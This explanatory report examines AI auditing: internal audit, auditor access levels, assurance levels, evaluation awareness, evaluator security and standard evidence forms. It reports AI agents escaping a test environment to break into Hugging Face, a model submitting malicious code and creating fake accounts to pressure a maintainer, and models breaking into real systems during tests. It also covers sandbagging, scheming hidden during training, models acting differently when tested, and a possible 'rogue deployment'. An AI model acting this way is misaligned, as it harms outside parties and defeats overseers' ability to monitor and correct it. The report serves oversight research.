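The findings also normally stay inside the company. Keeping them private can be useful when they describe a weakness that an attacker could exploit, but customers and regulators then learn of them only if the company decides to tell them. If the directors care more about releasing a model before competitors than about harm to the public, even an independent report to them may change nothing. Anthropic has dealt with part of this problem by pairing an internal review of one of its risk reports with an outside review by METR.

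### Whether internal audit reduces misconduct

Internal audit is widely used despite limited evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation used the three lines model, although the figure excludes people who had never heard of the model. Schuett looked for high-quality studies of whether the model reduces risk and found none.

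There is more research on internal audit by itself. Schuett cites three studies that found it helps prevent and identify fraud, and two that found it helps strengthen internal controls, but he reports no effect sizes. He gives slightly more detail on another study, by Carcello and colleagues (2020), who surveyed 37 audit heads at multinational companies in Germany and compared business units that internal audit had reviewed with unaudited units of the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk.

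Comparing units within a company is a good way to rule out differences between companies. But the sample is small, and the study measured perceived risk, so it can't show that misconduct fell. A manager who has just been through an audit may feel safer even if the risk hasn't changed.

Better evidence will be hard to get because researchers can't easily assign strong audit teams to companies at random. Companies that choose to have one may be more careful in other ways. The quality of the team also matters, as Abbott and colleagues' findings on competence and independence suggest. A study that compared companies with and without an audit team would mix good teams with ineffective ones.

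Even strong evidence about internal audit and fraud would only partly apply to AI. Fraud usually involves someone knowingly breaking a rule, and it leaves a trail in the accounts. An AI developer can follow every rule and still miss a dangerous capability because nobody thought of the right test. Internal audit therefore seems more likely to find that a company is ignoring its safety policy than that the policy is wrong.

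### The OpenAI dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI in 2026 shows how hard it can be for insiders to know what they may tell outsiders. In July, the company revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR reported its findings in late August.

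On 1 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, Korbak as METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

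OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that three researchers it dismissed mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A week later it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company has not published its specific reasons. It described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

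The link to METR comes from Korbak, who said OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting and its IT staff never completed her request to remove it. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Their joint letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

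In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told three of the company's oversight groups that their own conduct had been within the working norms of the time. They denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's latest model to the press. They also worried that the company might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

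The main factual disagreement is whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says the three researchers violated clear policies, while the researchers say that conduct that was normal one month became grounds for dismissal the next. The public evidence doesn't settle this, and the answer could differ for each researcher. An internal audit team that reported to the board could check what the written policy allowed, what managers had approved and whether other staff had done the same things without punishment.

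The effect on other employees depends only partly on who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who misuse confidential information. But if staff can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are allowed, the cautious ones will withhold information, including some that the evaluator needs. Schuett suggests that internal audit could serve as a confidential contact for employees with concerns, because it is independent of management but still inside the company. Such a contact would be less useful to someone like Korbak, whose work consisted of talking to outsiders.

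### The case for companies assessing themselves

The main arguments for self-assessment concern cost, secrecy and candour. Raji and colleagues come close to making these arguments for the industry, since all eight of Raji's co-authors worked at Google.

An internal team doesn't have to learn the company's systems from scratch for each audit, and it can follow up its own findings without a new contract. Automated checks can also reduce the number of interviews and document requests. These savings are plausible, but an internal audit still takes time from scarce safety staff, and it may need repeating if customers or regulators don't believe it. Gomez and colleagues cite surveys in which stakeholders trusted external assurance more.

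Secrecy is a stronger argument for keeping outside auditors out. Every outsider with access to weights or details of security controls is another person who could leak them, and some of this information could help someone cause a catastrophe. But this risk justifies restricting what outsiders can copy and take away more than it justifies excluding them. Clean rooms and time-limited access can protect much of this material from outsiders, just as they can from employees. Secrecy is also a poor reason to withhold material such as safety meeting minutes, which could embarrass the company but would rarely help an attacker.

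Internal audit seems better placed to uncover small mistakes, because engineers will admit them to a colleague but hide them from an outsider who might publish them. This advantage is less certain for serious mistakes, because internal auditors report to the people who can end an engineer's career. Schuett notes that senior staff may resist internal audit if they fear it will expose flaws in their work, especially if they could be personally liable. Staff might disclose more to an outside auditor who keeps what they say confidential and whose sources are legally protected.

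Schuett, Gomez and Raji all recommend internal audit alongside outside checks. Schuett argues that developers should not be able to "grade their own homework", and expects governments will eventually have to regulate frontier AI and may require developers to have an internal audit team.

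## What outside auditors are allowed to see

An outside auditor can judge only what the company lets them see, which has often been little more than what a customer sees. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Kolt and colleagues report that, as far as the public knew, voluntary outside audits of leading models had relied on "black-box" access. The auditors could send queries and read the answers, and sometimes received a short document describing the model. Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits also need "white-box" access, which lets auditors inspect the model's internals, and information about how the company built the model.

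### What each kind of access reveals

Auditors who can only query a system can show that it fails in a particular way, but they can't prove that it doesn't, because there are too many possible inputs to test. They also can't tell which part of the system produced an answer. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the refusal may have come from the model or from a separate filter.

How much an evaluator can learn from black-box access depends on its terms. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that safeguards on a released product can hide the model's capabilities, and query limits can leave too little data for a firm result. An evaluator with early access to a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse requests, can estimate the model's real capabilities much more accurately.

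*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access works on any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access and provides evidence about the system itself. The paper also describes the results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That guarantee fails if the company changes the system after the test, or if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

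Auditors who can fine-tune a model can test what it could do if someone trained away its safeguards. Developers train models not to use harmful abilities, but the abilities can remain, and researchers have undone safety training almost entirely by fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples. This is worth testing if customers can fine-tune the model or someone might steal its weights. A failed attempt is harder to interpret because, as Casper and colleagues note, developers can spend weeks or months finding the right fine-tuning settings, and an auditor without them may wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability.

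An auditor with access to a model's internals can look for problems that no query has triggered. One method searches for inputs that make the model fail by using gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would affect the output. It can find strings of apparent nonsense that bypass the model's safeguards and that a human tester would almost never think of.

Another method examines what the model represents internally. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. Querying the chatbot can only produce examples, but if a classifier trained on the model's internal signals can't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, the auditor has stronger evidence that the chatbot won't pander in this way. These methods are imperfect, and nobody has scaled them up to fully explain how a large model works.

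Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace can help show whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability, refused, or deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think-tank briefing, much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading traces. But a trace can omit the real basis for an answer, so a harmless-looking one doesn't rule out sandbagging.

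Training data and documents help an auditor find out where a problem came from and how the company responded. Casper and colleagues cite audits that found hateful and sexual content, including child abuse material, in widely used training datasets. The company's own test results help outsiders choose tests that staff haven't run. But documents only cover what someone wrote down, and the company usually decides which ones to hand over.

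Auditors can fill some of those gaps by interviewing staff, for example to learn whether anyone objected to a release. But staff may be guarded after disputes like the one over the OpenAI dismissals. A few evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee.

The names for these kinds of access don't have fixed meanings. Casper and colleagues class the probabilities behind a model's choice of words as "grey-box" access, which lies between black-box and white-box. Brundage and colleagues include nearly the same information in black-box access. Readers therefore can't tell from the term "black-box" alone what access the auditors had, so a report should list what they could do.

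### What has changed since 2024

Some evaluators now receive reasoning traces and have more time to work. But in January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that access still varied between evaluations, that evaluators often couldn't verify what companies told them, and that evaluators had days rather than weeks to do their work. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

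The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, without specifying what that means. The code allows for "best practice", "the state of the art" or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to three levels of access:

- Black-box access with minimal information counts as current best practice, and might suit a minor update.
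- Grey-box access with substantial information counts as the state of the art, and might suit a model with much greater abilities than the last one.
- White-box access with comprehensive information counts as more innovative, and might suit a model whose release depends on the results.

On this reading, a company could meet the code with the kind of access that Casper and colleagues called insufficient.

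### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by how much confidence they can support. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) combine access with time and method:

| Level | Duration | Main access | Can detect | Can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, reasoning traces, control over filters, company statements, a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
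| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some internals, control over all safeguards, full safety documents, samples of training logs, interviews across teams | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models' internals, training data, safety-related internal messages, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, compromised hardware, collusion between several parties |
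| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs of all computing, short-notice inspections, several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks, and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1, auditors largely accept the company's statements without checking them. A typical conclusion would be that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, auditors rerun some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They could then conclude that the company had followed its own rules for a release.

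AAL-3 would also require someone other than the auditee to pay the auditors. AAL-4 is meant to convince people who expect the company to cheat, and might one day help verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues want AAL-1 to be the minimum for all frontier AI now, and AAL-2 to apply soon to the most advanced developers, for example companies that have produced a system within the past year that was no more than three months behind the best. By their very uncertain estimates, an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They expected AAL-2 to be practical by the middle of 2026, but AAL-3 and AAL-4 not before 2027, even with heavy investment.

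The levels describe what an audit should be able to detect, but no track record yet shows how often it would do so. They would still make it harder for a company to present a three-week test of one model as proof that the whole company is safe. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors can.

### Why testing the finished model isn't enough

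Outside evaluators have mostly tested finished or nearly finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that such tests could miss a model that schemes. Signs of scheming might appear partway through training, while the model's reasoning is still easy to follow, and vanish before the end. Training may have removed the tendency, or the model may have learned when to hide it. Evaluators can't tell which happened by testing the finished model if nobody can understand its reasoning and it never misbehaves where people would notice.

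Developers can unintentionally make the problem worse. If they notice a model writing about how to fool its graders, they might respond by training it on examples of nicer-looking reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but many rounds may train the model to produce reasoning that looks good whether or not its behaviour has improved.

Apollo Research suggests three ways for outsiders to examine training:

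- Checkpoint tests examine versions of the model saved during training. The developer can run an outsider's tests and send back the results, or let the outsider query the saved versions and follow up on anything odd.
- Data inspections examine the examples, tasks and rewards used in training, and can show whether the developer accidentally rewarded bad behaviour.
- Process reviews examine a log of what went wrong during training and what the developer changed in response.

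Evaluators could practise on old training runs, where a leak would do less damage. They could also work during training, because testing a finished model delays its release.

Apollo Research plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in persuading companies to accept them. It also says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. When it published the proposal in July 2026, nobody had seen a scheming model emerge outside experiments. The case for process reviews seems stronger, because they could show whether a developer fixed the cause of a fault or only trained away the symptoms, which would be useful for ordinary faults too.

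Tests before release can also come too late, since companies use new models internally first. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the organization's first Frontier Risk Report. For that report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without people knowing. A test of one model before its release could not have produced this finding, because it concerns both the models and the monitoring around them.

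Results also go out of date after release. A company may keep several versions of a model, including some with weaker safeguards for particular customers. Adding a tool or loosening a filter can change what any of them will do. AISI recommends testing again when a model outperforms the previous best model, when the developer adds a feature such as web search, and when outside research makes a model's abilities easier to draw out.

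### Models that notice they are being tested

An outside test is informative only if the model behaves much as it would in ordinary use. A model can look safer than it is if it recognises the test, an ability researchers call "evaluation awareness". *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing this awareness from models increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding it reduced that behaviour.

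AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was in a test, or how much this changed its behaviour.

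Anthropic's own investigation came closer to measuring the effect. It used tools that read the model's internals, and an AI judge assessed whether awareness of a test had influenced a choice the model made. The AI judged that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic barely estimated how much behaviour changed, or whether the changes made the model look better or worse.

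An outside evaluator with only black-box access could not have done this investigation, and Apollo Research (2026) cites evaluation awareness as a reason to grant white-box access. Reasoning traces may become a poorer substitute for that access, because a model that can solve harder problems without writing anything down can also leave more out of its trace. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing any working, compared with about six minutes for the previous best.

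Models may also react to who is asking. In August 2026, Transluce published an experiment by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues using Claude Code, a programming tool that can show the model its user's email address. They invented or borrowed 280 user identities, in four groups of 70:

- well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers
- made-up people with the same employers
- celebrities from outside AI
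- ordinary Americans, as the baseline

Claude was given the same four kinds of task under each user identity, with 100 items in each test. It had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade answers and respond to borderline harmful requests. The right response never depended on who the user was.

The average differences were small but statistically clear. With well-known people in AI, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said fell by 1.4 percentage points, and its estimated chance of solving a problem fell by 1.5 points. Its grades dropped by 0.11 on a ten-point scale. It refused these users' borderline requests about as often as anyone else's.

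Some individuals had much larger effects. Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they seemed to come from Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. It was 14 points more likely to do so when they seemed to come from Emily Bender, a linguist. The researchers also compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from several companies. Confidence was lower with Askell in 22, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

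In the main experiment, Claude mentioned the user's identity in under 1% of the reasoning traces and summaries, so reading them would rarely have revealed the effect. An average shift of a point or two wouldn't overturn most audit results. The larger shifts could matter if one well-known researcher ran all the tests under their own name. An evaluator could check for this by repeating some tests under several ordinary identities, although tests with made-up users wouldn't reveal behaviour that appears only with real, recognisable people.

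### Why companies limit access

Companies worry that evaluators will leak information, misuse models or help rivals. Charnock and colleagues accept that these risks exist. Researchers have worked out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it returned. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model for a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time.

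Clean rooms can reduce some of these risks. A company can also let auditors analyse a model remotely without copying the weights, or let them develop tests on a mock model and have staff run those tests on the real one. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a rival, because AI developers regularly recruit from each other.

Apollo Research distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk from secrets that fit in a few sentences. A company can protect the first kind, such as training data, by limiting how much leaves its servers. For the second kind, such as the design of a new algorithm, it has to rely mainly on non-disclosure agreements, because evaluators can't unlearn what they've been told. Access to large amounts of raw data may therefore be easier to grant safely than a short conversation about how the company trained the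 model.

In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as auditing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that outside assessments can complement internal ones but not replace them, and that they are especially valuable for models close to dangerous capability thresholds.

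Evaluators also need to keep some information from developers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of test questions, which a developer could train its model to answer. Secure hardware could hide the model from the evaluator and the test from the developer. Anthropic and AISI have tried one such system, but only on small models that weren't in public use.

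Recent accidents give companies reason to be careful about who runs these tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The same evaluation partner had built all four tests and had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard for such tests.

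AISI had an incident of its own in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm and that AISI has since tightened its security. Evaluators need access to models without safeguards to find out what the models can do, so they also have to contain those models.

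Outside scrutiny also helped uncover one of Anthropic's four cases. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. Staff came across the missing transcripts while preparing material to share with METR.

### How evaluators protect secrets

METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted within the organisation. For an unreleased model at the strictest level, only the researchers working on the evaluation know which company made it. Everyone refers to it by a codename such as "playful-panda", and only those researchers can see its answers. New staff practise handling awkward questions. The policy warns them that even saying METR doesn't have access to a model can reveal confidential information, because people can work out the rest by elimination.

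METR also tells staff not to comment on AI companies based on private information, and to avoid sweeping comparisons between them outside official statements. These rules probably make companies more willing to share information, but they also limit what METR's researchers can tell the public, who might benefit from those comparisons.

METR described these controls in February 2026, and attackers got past some of its other defences the next month. METR (2026) later disclosed that a researcher had put an AI-written app on a personal cloud server, where a fault disabled the login. An attacker asked one of the researcher's AI agents for the key to METR's account with a model developer, and the agent revealed it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 of credits that the developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often use large amounts of computing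 and the account had no spending limit. The key gave access only to public models.

In May, attackers began probing METR's systems, possibly to gain access to frontier models. Around the same time, a bug in METR's public website exposed unpublished evaluation data, which accidentally included some from sensitive models. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered the bug. It has since separated its public website from its internal systems, hired a head of security and begun monitoring for unusual use of its keys.

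METR's restrictions on sensitive data seem to have limited the damage in March, but they failed in May because someone had put sensitive data in the wrong database. An evaluator that works with several leading developers is an attractive target because one breach could expose data from all of them.

### Testing without permission

METR learned of the bug from an independent security researcher, who reported it privately. METR took the faulty service offline and paid a reward. Software companies have long encouraged this kind of reporting, which gives the owner a chance to fix a problem before it becomes public.

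Outside researchers who test AI systems risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot will help with fraud has to ask it to, which may break the company's terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies make two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research in the public interest from legal action if the researchers follow established practice for reporting security flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect the researchers from having their accounts closed.

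The most important condition is that companies should not be the only judges of whether a researcher acted in good faith. When the paper appeared, Meta and Anthropic reserved that judgment for themselves, so a researcher whose findings embarrassed either company would have depended on it for protection.

Companies can reasonably object that people caught misusing a model could then claim to be researchers. Requiring researchers to follow published rules on testing and reporting would make this harder, though someone independent would still have to settle disputes. Brundage and colleagues support safe harbours limited in this way, and want them written so that nobody escapes liability for real harm.

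Reporting an AI flaw to one company may also not be enough, because the same weakness can affect several developers. Casper and colleagues describe attacks that researchers developed on openly available models and that then worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Under a safe harbour, researchers can test without a contract or a non-disclosure agreement, and the company doesn't choose what they look for. But a safe harbour doesn't give them deeper access, and most would still be limited to queries.

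## Information exchanged before an audit and standard forms for evidence

An auditor with a contract can ask the people who built a model where its problems are, while outsiders testing without the developer's help have to guess. Auditors should ask many of these questions before testing starts, in a pre-audit information exchange where the two sides agree on claims, scope, documents, access and publication terms. The company can also steer the audit most easily at this stage, because the auditor doesn't yet know enough to notice what is missing.

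Suppose a company lets AI agents write code and run experiments on its own systems, and asks an auditor to confirm that "no unauthorised action occurred in internal use last quarter".

### The company states its claims

An auditor can work out from a company's claim what evidence ought to exist. For example, a company can't know that its agents did nothing unauthorised unless it records their actions and has some way to pick out unauthorised ones, so the auditor can ask for the records and the detection method. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building outside assessments around developers' safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify.

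OpenAI sorts the claims that evaluations test into three types: what a model can do, how well a safeguard holds up, and how models compare under the same conditions. Confusing these types leads to bad conclusions, for example when someone treats a hacking test as a measure of the model's ability even though filters were on during the test.

The company can steer the audit by making only the claims it can easily support. If it has good logs for its coding agents and poor ones for its research agents, it might offer a claim about coding agents alone. That claim could be true and still leave out the agents most likely to cause trouble. An auditor can guard against this by listing the main risks first and asking for a claim about each. If the company makes no claim about a risk, the auditor learns that its evidence there may be weak.

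### The parties fix scope and criteria

Next, the parties have to agree on what the words in the claim mean. Staff are very useful for this because they know, for example, that research agents have wider permissions than coding agents. But they also have a stake in which definition is chosen. If "unauthorised" means "against the agent's written permissions", an agent that finds a colleague's password and uses it has done nothing unauthorised unless someone thought to forbid it.

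The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three jobs that a company can give an outside assessor. The assessor can confirm the company's own work, test the same conclusion with different methods, or supply skills and staff that the company lacks. If the company monitors its AI agents, for example, an assessor hired for confirmation would check whether it ran the monitoring properly. An assessor hired to use different methods might try to get an agent to do something forbidden without setting off an alarm. A company could pay only for confirmation and let readers assume that the assessor had tested the conclusion with different methods.

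The Frontier Model Forum says confirmation may be enough for models far from dangerous capability thresholds. This is reasonable if the model's distance from those thresholds has been measured reliably. But that measurement usually comes from the company's own tests, so the decision to do a light review depends partly on the evidence being reviewed.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Writing down the criteria before anyone sees the results removes one way an audit could end up protecting the company, which can't then redefine "unauthorised" to exclude whatever the auditor finds.

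### The auditor asks, and the company returns an inventory

To check a company's whole safety argument, reviewers need to see how the company identified the risks and ran its tests, what the tests found and what thresholds it used for decisions. The Frontier Model Forum adds that to rerun a test, they may need the exact prompts, the scoring rules and a nearly identical version of the model. For the claim about agents, the auditor would also want incident reports and the monitoring system's past alerts.

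An auditor should first ask for a list of every agent in use and every place where each agent's actions are recorded, because an auditor can't request the logs of an agent they don't know about.

The company replies with an inventory of the evidence it has and marks the gaps. It may never have recorded something, may have deleted it, may be withholding it, or may not know whether it exists. The reason matters because only withheld evidence can be obtained by negotiation, and a deletion after an incident warrants separate questions.

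Compiling the inventory can also teach the company something, as Anthropic learned when preparing transcripts for METR turned up a break-in it had missed.

A dishonest company could mark documents it is withholding as non-existent. Interviews help to catch this, because an engineer may mention a weekly safety report that isn't in the inventory, but they are less useful when the people who knew about the documents have left. When a company has a good reason to withhold something, such as details that could help someone build a weapon, an independent body can read it and state publicly whether it supports the company's claim. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) recommends this for sensitive test results.

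### Both sides agree terms

The company and the outside evaluator both have information to keep secret. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the evaluator has to protect its test questions. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), outside evaluations at Anthropic ran on settings that stopped the company from storing the evaluations' content. The evaluators then shared summaries of their first findings so that Anthropic could reproduce the findings and compare them with its own.

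Sharing early findings with the company helps prevent mistakes. For example, staff might explain that an alarming action in the logs was a planned drill. But sharing them also gives the company time to argue the auditor out of a correct finding before anyone else hears of it. One fix is to limit the company to written factual corrections and let the auditor publish the ones it rejected.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and to be open about their methods, findings, access and the broader terms of the work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to part of this for a four-month project by allowing Apollo to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This right is valuable even if the company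 can remove details from the report, because readers can still learn that the auditor never saw the research agents' logs.

The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that AEF-1 can't address companies' use of future access as leverage over current work. Good terms don't protect an auditor who hopes to be invited back from this pressure. Such an auditor might accept a narrow claim or a vague inventory, and then never have to soften a finding.

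### Four forms compared

If every auditor negotiates these steps from scratch, the less experienced ones will forget to ask for things. A standard form gives them less to remember. The shortest version, in Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, has three questions: what is someone claiming, what did they actually test, and what shows that the test supports the claim?

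Four longer forms divide up the work differently:

- Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, offer a set of materials for examining one AI system from the first idea to monitoring after launch.
- Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a checklist for the context of an audit, such as who did it and who paid.
- STREAM, the standard from McCaslin and colleagues, covers how companies report tests of whether a model knows dangerous chemistry and biology.
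- A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The Frontier Model Forum describes its main ingredients.

| Field | Kim and colleagues | Audit Cards | STREAM | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim or criterion | Best practice for each stage of development | Goal and scope of the evaluation | The threat a test concerns, and which results would rule it in or out | A specific safety claim |
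| Evidence | Interviews, data, code, models and documents | Procedures, and how scores relate to the goal | Test items, grading, model version, prompting, statistics and human comparison | Test results and documents that support each claim |
| People | Who is responsible at each stage | Auditors' expertise, background, selection and pay | Graders and the human comparison group | No standard field |
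| Access | A separate grade for inadequate access | Type of access, computing, time and funding | Which safeguards were on, and time to interpret results | No standard field |
| Limits | Steps needed to reach the next grade | Assumptions, limitations and when the result expires | Uncertainty, disagreements and what would falsify the conclusion | Assumptions, and conditions under which the claim holds |
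| Conclusion | One of four grades | No grade | The company's conclusion, tied to its evidence | Whether the argument supports the claim |

A safety case is the only one of the four designed to show how the evidence supports a conclusion. Reviewers follow the argument and look for weak steps. The Frontier Model Forum lists some common ones, including circular reasoning, ignoring contrary results and treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. But a safety case describes how the company intends its safeguards to work, and a reviewer who only reads it won't learn whether they work that way in practice.

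Kim and colleagues' materials are the most useful for finding out what insiders know. Their responsibility matrix lists six groups (leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected communities) against seven stages of a system's life. The auditor identifies who fills each role and uses an interview protocol with questions for that role. A maturity matrix then grades each topic as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading.

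Each topic gets one grade for the process and another for the outcome. A team that carefully studied how its tool would fit into existing work could earn a high process grade but a low outcome grade if the tool fits badly. The report template combines the grades into one of four verdicts on the whole system. The lowest is that the auditor had inadequate access, so a company can't pass by withholding evidence. The other three range from failing baseline expectations to meeting best practice.

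### What the forms show about existing reports

Staufer and colleagues used their checklist to score 20 reports on leading AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025. They gave each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for full. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on integrity, which covers how the auditors were chosen and paid. None of the reports stated when its results would expire.

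Many of these were companies' own reports, which had no outside auditor to describe. Only 3 of the 20 gave details of selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those details mostly concerned people recruited for comparison with the model. Only 2 of the 21 laws, policies and other frameworks that Staufer and colleagues checked asked for disclosure of the auditors' access.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Of the 23 criteria counted, 16 were each at least partly met by one or more reports, so companies could improve a good deal by copying each other. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, fully describing how testers got the best performance out of the model, and saying what result would prove the conclusion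 wrong.

OpenAI's report on its o3 model shows how much a missing detail can matter. It gave o3 a score of 59% on a virology test, the same as the older o1, using a version where the model picks a single correct answer. On a harder version, where the model has to pick all the correct answers, the test's designers later measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. The designers recommended the harder version only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI wasn't ignoring their advice. But a reader who saw only the first comparison could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

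Reed, McCaslin and Righetti all helped to write STREAM, and deciding whether a report met a criterion took some judgment. They reduced the risk of bias by having two analysts score most tests separately and by inviting the companies to object. All three reports predate STREAM, so the study can't show whether companies report more once they have the form.

### How Kim and colleagues tested their framework

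Two of the researchers tried the framework on two real systems. The first was a tool that labelled business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. The second was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed seven people for that case. They also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation of the framework and asked what they thought of it.

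The interviews revealed problems in both projects. The firm had started the labelling tool because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it would work. The team hadn't properly consulted the intended users, and one designer described "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the tool affected people but couldn't get concrete information. Both projects had lost staff who knew the early history, and the housing tool's team had gone through three versions.

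This is some evidence that structured interviews can bring out what insiders know. It says much less about the framework as a whole:

- The researchers collected no data, performance records or documentation from either system. They therefore didn't test the half of the framework that grades outcomes against such evidence.
- They used the first system to design the maturity matrix and then applied the matrix to the same system, so it was bound to fit fairly well.
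- The labelling tool had already been shut down, so the findings couldn't improve it.
- Nobody compared the framework with an ordinary interview by a competent auditor, which might have found the same problems.

The researchers found the experts through their own networks and referrals, and none used the framework in the study. Most found it sound and easy to learn. They disagreed about how likely mistakes were, and one thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI, which is what frontier companies build. Another couldn't "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance.

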